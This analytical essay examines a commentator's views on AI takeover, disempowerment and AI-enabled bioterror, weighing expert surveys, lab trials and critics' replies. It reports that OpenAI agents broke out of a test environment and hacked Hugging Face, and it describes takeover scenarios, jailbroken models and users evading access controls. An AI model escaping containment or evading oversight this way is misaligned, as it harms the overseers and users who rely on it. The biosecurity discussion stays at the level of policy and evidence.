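Another chapter covers Smith's "Stoner AI" theory. Judging by its name, the theory is that an AI would find it easier to make itself content than to conquer anything. This is partly plausible, because people do change what they want, and an AI with vague or conflicting goals has no single goal to protect. But even a contented AI needs electricity, so it would have a reason to stop anyone who might cut off the supply.

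Smith's later prediction that the genie will come before the god makes his position harder to defend. Once an AI has a god's stable goals, it has no reason to change them. It would have to become harmless earlier, while its goals are still shifting, and Smith hasn't publicly explained why they would shift toward peace.

He also told Shapira that most forecasters consider death by superintelligence extremely unlikely. That does not fairly describe AI researchers, as Smith himself reported in September 2026, citing a large 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median researcher gave a 5–10% chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome, depending on the wording of the question, and the average was between 15% and 20%. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said there was not yet a plan for aligning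 a superintelligence. Such people know a lot about current AI but may still be wrong about a mind nobody has built. Even so, Smith had called the arguments for this danger "just patently wrong", which is a lot more confidence than the survey supports.

### Losing control without dying

*You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* can look like a retreat from these doubts, since Smith compared living with AI to sleeping beside a tiger. He observed that people keep pets smaller and weaker than themselves so that they can train them and, if necessary, restrain them. Humans had never had to think about intelligence this way, because nothing on the planet was smarter than they were. He did not think it mattered whether AI thinks as people do, since a submarine outruns any fish without paddling fins.

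He predicted disempowerment there, meaning that people will no longer decide what happens to them. He considers that inevitable, but he does not expect extermination. Even the gloomy post ended with the hope that superintelligence would save people from low fertility, fascist overlords and the end of human-driven science. He later described the future he had in mind as a much nicer version of how the United States treats Native Americans today.

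Many people who worry about AI takeover would count that outcome as a takeover. Smith's low estimate covers only the risk that a superintelligence kills us or brings down civilization, not the risk that we lose control. He and his critics differ partly over how control passes. An AI might seize it, or people might hand over one decision after another because the machine decides better, which could happen even if the AI isn't hostile.

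Smith's coexistence argument isn't enough to support the happy ending, because an AI with little reason to kill people may have just as little reason to look after them. The argument also doesn't cover accidents. The rabbit that bit Smith was only trying to move a towel, and a powerful AI could likewise kill people without ever deciding that genocide was worth the risk.

His physical argument is better, at least for now. AI still needs people to mine its minerals and make its chips and robots, so if it killed those workers before it could replace them, it would eventually run out of working chips. But needing the workers alive doesn't give an AI a reason to leave them in charge, and Smith's own description of a robot uprising included enslavement.

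The protection is also temporary. In the tiger post, Smith expected heavy investment to give AI increasing control of the physical world, and he thought researchers would eventually solve its lack of long-term memory. He also expects AI to become smart enough to get around any physical safeguard, so he wants people to start hardening society against such an attack now. Once an AI controls its whole supply chain, it no longer needs people, and their safety depends entirely on the coexistence argument being right.

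### How to frighten Washington

The second interview became heated when Smith accused Shapira of failing at something that could mean the life or death of his species. He said that Shapira's and Yudkowsky's record of getting policymakers to act was "nil", and that clear warnings about superintelligence make action less likely even if they are true. He argued that governments do not take drastic steps against something that has never happened, and gave the example that people had warned for years that somebody might fly a plane into a building, but nobody did anything. When Smith talks to officials in Washington, they first ask whether he is "with the Yudkowsky people".

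He advised campaigners to decide which policy would reduce the danger, then work backward to whatever will move officials to adopt it. He said they should begin with bioterror carried out using today's AI agents, or slightly better ones, because officials who aren't scared by that won't be scared by superintelligence. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini gave similar but gentler advice in *Machines of ruthless efficiency*. He asked people who fear doom to talk to the public about serious risks it is willing to hear about, and asked everyone else to see doom as the same worries taken one step further.

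Shapira allowed that Smith might be right about some policy discussions. If the real danger were a human-made supervirus rather than superintelligence, he said, it would be a shame that Yudkowsky's followers spend their time on the more extreme story. But he did not see how to get good policy while nearly everyone's P(doom) was far too low, so he debates people about it. Smith replied that Shapira would never raise it enough, since Shapira himself had just called Smith's update almost unique. Shapira also said that some people in Washington support MIRI's message, though some of them will not yet say so publicly.

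Smith's rule about governments is too strong. In 1995, states agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in war, although giving them up was a smaller sacrifice than halting AI would be. His strategy is also weak because people frightened of bioterror will ask for protection against it. They may get stricter checks on who can order DNA, but those checks would not slow a company that is building a superintelligence. A campaigner who shares Shapira's beliefs would still have to persuade people that superintelligence itself is dangerous.

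Earlier in the interview, Shapira had asked whether Yudkowsky deserved some credit, since he and others had said in 2023 that LLMs looked like progress toward agents. "No, not at all," Smith answered. He had lowered his opinion of Yudkowsky, and thought the fixation of Yudkowsky's followers on superintelligence had made it much harder to warn policymakers about anything. He said that Yudkowsky's existence had raised P(doom). This does not answer Shapira's question, because someone can foresee a technology correctly and still be a terrible lobbyist. Smith had failed to foresee agents in 2023, which he explained partly by saying that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had got him thinking about paperclip maximizers.

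Six months after the interview came out, events tested his political theory. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His post had 170 million views within days. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) reported in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that dozens of politicians in the US and abroad were calling for new safety rules. Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk. Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed. Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of 20 years. Nine months earlier, Smith had written that anyone who wanted complete safety should arrest the people building superintelligence, as the Turing Cops do in the novel *Neuromancer*.

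These events count against Smith's claim that nobody can scare policymakers with superintelligence. Coxon very bluntly gave the warning that Smith had called useless, rather than starting with bioterror, and politicians responded.

But Smith was right that people react to events. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google over similar fears in 2023, and Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024, but neither departure had nearly as much effect as Coxon's. By the time Coxon resigned, OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Amodei cited that attack as one reason he had become more worried. Smith admitted he did not know why Coxon's post had spread so much further than earlier warnings, but suggested the attack as a possible cause. If so, a small disaster had made a large one easier to imagine, as his theory predicts. Because the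 attack involved disobedient AI, it made takeover an easier story to tell than bioterror.

Attention has also not yet led to policy. President Trump was resisting calls for a slowdown, and Congress has not passed Sanders's bill. Smith argued in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that skeptics and China still had to become "properly scared". At least one skeptic, the computer scientist Cal Newport, supported intervention without being scared. He called for it in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* because Anthropic employees seemed willing to risk a catastrophe he did not believe in. China is the harder problem, because a slowdown that binds only American companies would let Chinese ones catch up.

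Despite the new attention, Smith remained unconvinced by the campaigners' view of the problem. Much of the debate that autumn was about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster as it gets smarter. In September, he published a guest post by Naam arguing that no such explosion was imminent. By November, Smith was "increasingly skeptical" that people should be having that discussion.

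## His bioterror warning of August 2026 and its critics

Smith had advised campaigners to begin with bioterror when they warn governments, and on 28 August 2026 he published his own warning about it. *Here's how we're all going to die* sets the story of the angry teenager with a jailbroken AI in 2029. About a tenth of humanity survives, which Smith thought too few to keep civilization going. He called this the first apocalyptic vision he had ever found plausible. His off-the-cuff estimates were a 10% or so chance that AI-enabled bioterror ends civilization and about a 30% chance that it causes "truly world-changing levels of destruction".

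He gave no deadline for either figure and did not define world-changing destruction, so nobody could check the 30% against events. The story's ending is also less plausible than he suggests. Losing nine people in ten would wreck an industrial economy, but Smith did not explain why the survivors would fall all the way back to the Neolithic. They would number over 800 million, roughly the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century.

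For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reported AI experts' estimates, from May and June 2026, of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put it at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and at 0.08%, 1% and 2% if progress is slow. Smith's 10% equals the highest of these medians, although his estimate covers only bioterror and a much worse outcome. The panel also thought that a smaller AI disaster would more likely come from infrastructure failures or cyberattacks than from people deliberately turning AI into a weapon.

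### What the expert surveys asked

Smith complained that too few people were working on the problem, while commentators worried about jobs and AI safety campaigners wanted to prevent superintelligence altogether. He added that biological risk "doesn't stand out" in surveys of experts, and linked to two of them. It could not have stood out in either, because neither included a separate question about it.

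In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues analyzed responses from 4,260 researchers. One question asked for their single biggest worry about AI, and the team sorted the answers into about 50 categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, while existential risk accounted for 3.4%. No category covered biology, so answers about engineered viruses were probably counted as malicious use. The researchers responded in June and July 2024, well before the agents that changed Smith's mind.

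The other survey gives Smith more support than he noticed. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. One of its 24 risks combined cyberattacks with weapons of every kind, including biological ones. More experts (26.8%) chose it as a top-three concern than any other risk. Those who rated its severity gave it a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or 12% if governments and companies took practical precautions. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a very expensive cyberattack would count, and nobody can tell how much of the 21% is about viruses.

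### Vaccines

Smith listed five reasons people give for not worrying: AI will make vaccines, doomsday viruses don't occur in nature, designing one is extremely hard, terrorists lack laboratory experience, and nobody has done it yet. He answered the vaccine argument in the public part of the post and kept most of the rest for paying subscribers. His public introduction to the December talk with Naam discusses many of the same points.

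Smith objects to relying on vaccines because they take time. Work on a vaccine starts only when people notice the disease, and by then the virus is already spreading. Even if AI designed a vaccine within hours, people would still have to manufacture it, ship it and get the public to line up for it. Distributing the Covid vaccines took months after their makers knew how to produce them. Alex Tabarrok, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, agreed, arguing in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* (2026) that faster science does not automatically mean faster defense, because institutions have to turn a discovery into doses.

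Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who works on defenses against engineered pandemics, raised a different worry in *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid* (2026). He wrote that defenses that work against "blind evolution" will fail against a competent attacker who can see them and design around them. If he is right, even a vaccine that arrives on time might not work.

Smith's point about timing is the stronger of the two because it requires no special skill from the attacker, but the delay he describes is also the easier problem to fix. In his story the drugs work but reach only 5% of people in time, so stockpiles and faster delivery would save many more. Esvelt's attacker, by contrast, has to design a virus that spreads, kills and defeats known defenses. Each added requirement makes the design harder, and biologists disagree about whether anyone could meet even the first two.

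### Does nature set a limit?

Claus Wilke, a computational biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote the most detailed reply to Smith. The note *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, on Doug Belshaw's website, quotes it at length. Wilke pointed out that, unlike Smith, he had designed viruses on a computer, and that he develops and tests AI systems for designing proteins. He accepted that someone might one day use AI to make a biological agent that kills hundreds or a few thousand people, but he was "quite confident" that an attack killing millions was not a worry for at least a few decades.

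His main argument is that deadlier viruses generally spread less easily. He gives the example of influenza, whose common form spreads easily, while bird flu is deadlier but has not caused a pandemic among people. He wrote that nobody has done the basic science needed to make a virus both that deadly and that contagious, and that an AI could not work it out without long and expensive experiments. He compared the belief that it could to religion. He also argued that a moderately deadly virus kills the most people overall, because those with mild cases carry on as usual and infect others. He considered Covid close to that ideal, so he doubted that a designed virus could do more damage.

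In December, Smith and Naam posted an answer to the argument from nature, though it did not mention Wilke. They argued that natural viruses kill people by accident, in the course of reproducing, whereas a person with an AI could set out to kill. This is a good reason not to treat the worst natural disease as an upper limit, because evolution favors viruses that spread, not ones that would end civilization. But it shows only that evolution has not selected for such a virus. Wilke claims that people do not know how to make one either, and Smith's only answer to that was that AI might find out how.

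Wilke goes too far when he treats Covid as close to the worst possible case. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza killed a far larger share of humanity than Covid did. Civilization survived both. Medicine was much worse then, but the history still suggests that a disaster could be far worse than Covid without ending civilization. Smith's 30% estimate for world-changing destruction presumably refers to disasters of that kind.

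### How hard is the design?

Three weeks before Smith's post, researchers published the first viruses whose genomes an AI had written. The New York Times (2026) reported that a team at the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, taught an AI to recognize patterns in natural DNA and then write new genomes. The viruses infect only bacteria, and doctors might one day use viruses like them as medicines. According to *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code* (2026), the AI produced about 700,000 designs. The researchers built the 285 most promising, and 16 worked. Some of the 16 attacked their bacteria more effectively than the natural virus the team had based them on.

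That is a success rate of 5.6%, close to the rate in Smith's story, where the AI designs 100 viruses and five of them work. The similarity is weak support for his guess because the two rates measure different things. The Arc designs had to infect bacteria in a dish, which the team could check quickly and safely, and they started from a virus that was already good at it. Smith's five have to spread through humanity and kill most of it, which no laboratory test could confirm in advance. The experiment is good evidence that AI can write a working genome for a simple virus, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can give a human virus properties that no known virus has.

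In September, Sam Rodriques, who founded the AI-for-science organization FutureHouse, wrote that he agreed with David Bellamy that people were "totally miscalibrated" about the risk of AI designing dangerous viruses. He objected to talk of the literal end of the world and expected the benefits to medicine to be much larger. Those benefits justify caution about restricting AI in biology, but they do not make an attack less likely. Smith had already addressed the comparison in a passage he added on the day his August post appeared. He wrote that the benefits of earlier technologies had outweighed the harm from their misuse, but that with AI bioterrorism "that might not be the case".

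Esvelt replied to Rodriques that he wished the skeptics were right and his years of building defenses had been wasted. He asked colleagues not to "casually assert with confidence" that nothing biological could bring down civilization. He argued that a scientist who cannot see a way to do it has not shown that nobody can, especially since anyone careful who did see a way would keep quiet. Esvelt cited Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 after reading Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy. This is a fair warning against overconfidence, but Esvelt's view is very hard to test, because if careful people stay silent, outsiders would hear the same thing whether or not such designs exist.

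In the excerpts that Smith and Naam published, Esvelt also argued that any single design will probably fail, as most projects in biology do, but that an attacker with enough "shots on goal" is a serious problem. How serious depends on each design's chance of working. With 100 independent designs that each have a 5% chance, at least one will work 99.4% of the time. If each has a chance of one in 10,000, the figure is about 1%. The designs also may not be independent. If an AI misunderstands how deadliness and spread are related, all 100 could fail for the same reason. Esvelt is right that a low success rate alone should not reassure anyone, but nobody has measured how often such designs would work.

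### What laboratory trials found

In 2023 Smith had argued that a chatbot is only a faster search engine. Jasper Götting of SecureBio said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the difference between the two is "pretty stark", because an LLM gathers and combines information that a searcher would probably fail to find. Tabarrok compared using an LLM to repairing a washing machine with a tutor at your side instead of a manual. Skeptics answer that laboratory work requires hands-on skill. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) called the large amount of manual work a barrier to making weapons.

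The nonprofit Active Site tested this in a randomized trial in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 novices tasks in a real laboratory. Half could use LLMs, and the others could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain the differences. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

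Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, even a doubling of the success rate. But it does show that mid-2025 chatbots could not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within weeks. AI had by then already outscored expert virologists on the written test that Smith cited in February, but that knowledge was evidently not enough to get a beginner through the laboratory work.

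Trials of written work have found larger effects. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how to solve ai biosecurity* cites results from May 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 raised people's performance 2.53-fold. Participants in that trial planned on paper, in small groups, and did no experiments. Together, the trials suggest that AI helped much more with written work than with hands-on work.

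This supports Wilke and the other skeptics about the AI of 2025. It is weaker evidence about 2029, because models have improved greatly since 2025. The trials also do not directly test Smith's scenario, in which a teenager leaves the design to an AI and the laboratory work to other people. In that scenario, the teenager's lack of laboratory skill matters less than whether a laboratory would agree to do the work.

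### Why nobody has done it

Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience about why bioterrorist attacks are so rare. The resulting article, *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts only one fatal attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. Biological weapons are hard to make and bad as weapons. An attacker cannot aim a virus or control when it spreads, and cannot vaccinate his own side without giving himself away. For almost any purpose a bomb or a gun is cheaper and more reliable, and AI makes attacks with those weapons easier too.

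This explains well why terrorists with a cause have stayed away from viruses. It does not apply to someone who wants to kill everybody, because he does not need to target anyone in particular. Olvera's experts disagreed widely about how many people could already act on such a wish. One estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 Americans in universities alone have the skills and access to misuse viral genomes, while another estimated only 40 to 70 Americans. If the lower estimate is right, it is no surprise that none of them has wanted to end the world, and their restraint is weak evidence of what would happen if AI gave millions of people the same ability.

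Smith wrote that plenty of people were willing to ask an AI for such weapons. As an example, he shared a post about Aafia Siddiqui, an American-educated scientist serving 86 years in a US prison, who, according to the journalist Annie Jacobsen, had plans for a biological weapon. The case is evidence of motive, but she was arrested long before chatbots, and the plans came to nothing. More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's September threat report, which Tabarrok reported described five cases of researchers using the company's models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Some had got around access controls and hidden what they were doing. Nobody knows whether they intended to build a weapon.

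Esvelt described the secret Soviet bioweapons program, in which tens of thousands of researchers worked for decades on several diseases and prepared smallpox for use in war. Investigators later linked a 1971 smallpox outbreak to one of its open-air tests. The program shows that governments will build weapons that could also kill their own people. It also counts somewhat against Smith's argument, because all that effort is not known to have produced anything able to end civilization. AI would have to replace the work of a very large institution as well as the skills of one expert.

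Smith and Naam told people who want to see an attack before they accept the risk that "I don't believe AI can kill us until we actually die" is a foolish way to manage risk. They are right, but this is a reason to prepare for an attack and doesn't establish how likely one is.

### The comparison with mathematics

Smith's main reply to the biologists was that experts keep underestimating AI. In October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but AI proved it within weeks. Smith acknowledged that biology is not mathematics, and that if it were, "doomsday pathogens would have already arrived *today*".

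A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, so an AI can find its mistakes and try again thousands of times a day without doing any physical experiments. Because no program can check whether a new virus would spread through a population, biologists must build it and test it in cells or animals, which takes weeks and still leaves them unsure how it would behave in people. AI should therefore advance more slowly in virology than in mathematics, according to the conditions for automation that Smith set out in February.

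He also used a result from biology itself. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would match a team of top virologists on the troubleshooting test. The median expert expected it in 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2034. AI had already done it by April 2025. The forecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress, as Smith says experts usually do. But the test has written questions with known answers, so it is more like mathematics than an experiment. The error shows that people underestimated AI's knowledge of virology, which doesn't establish that they underestimate how soon AI will make a virus that works.

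Smith's third piece of evidence is slightly stronger. In November 2026 OpenAI reported laboratory tests of proteins that its general-purpose GPT-6 models had designed without help from specialized biology models. Chris Hayduk, whose reaction Smith shared, said nothing else had changed his mind so much about AI in biology. Designing a protein that works in a laboratory is real biological engineering, but testing one protein is still much easier than predicting an epidemic.

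Smith made a better argument in the same post, one that doesn't depend on the comparison with mathematics. He wrote that defenses should be judged against what AI will be able to do by the time they are ready. If a worldwide system takes ten years to build, it is no comfort that AI cannot design a supervirus today or next year. Even Wilke promised safety only for "another few decades". Someone who thinks Wilke is probably right, but allows a modest chance that he is wrong by twenty years, has good reason to start building defenses now.

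### What to build

Smith and Naam list early warning systems, better vaccines and treatments, and sterilizing indoor air as defenses. Smith thinks these are necessary but not sufficient, because programmers can rewrite software until it is nearly impossible to break into, whereas "our bodies will never be fortresses". He therefore also wants to prevent anyone from creating bioweapons. Steph Guerra made a similar case for several layers of defense in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026), and urged governments to build them before AI's ability to help make weapons becomes undeniable.

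Tabarrok proposed measures that would work even under mediocre politicians. Cities would test wastewater for new diseases, and prediction markets would give public warning. Scientists would develop libraries of vaccines in advance and plan trials in which volunteers agree to be infected, so that testing could start at once. A trust fund would hold emergency money, and governments would form temporary partnerships with companies, as the United States did to speed up Covid vaccines. Most of these measures shorten the delay that Smith worries about. Those that rely on vaccines would do less against Esvelt's attacker, who designs around vaccines, but cleaner air does not depend on recognizing the virus.

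Wilke also recommends disease surveillance, research into fast vaccines and antivirals, and better indoor air, because they protect people from Covid, measles and future natural diseases. He accused people who write about AI superviruses of frightening readers to sell subscriptions, yet he and Smith would spend public money on many of the same things. They have more to disagree about on prevention. Limits on what AI may do in biology would slow honest researchers and, if Wilke is right, bring very little benefit. The limits would also have to cover models that large companies don't control, such as the one in Smith's story, a jailbroken Chinese model that is already behind the best available in 2029.
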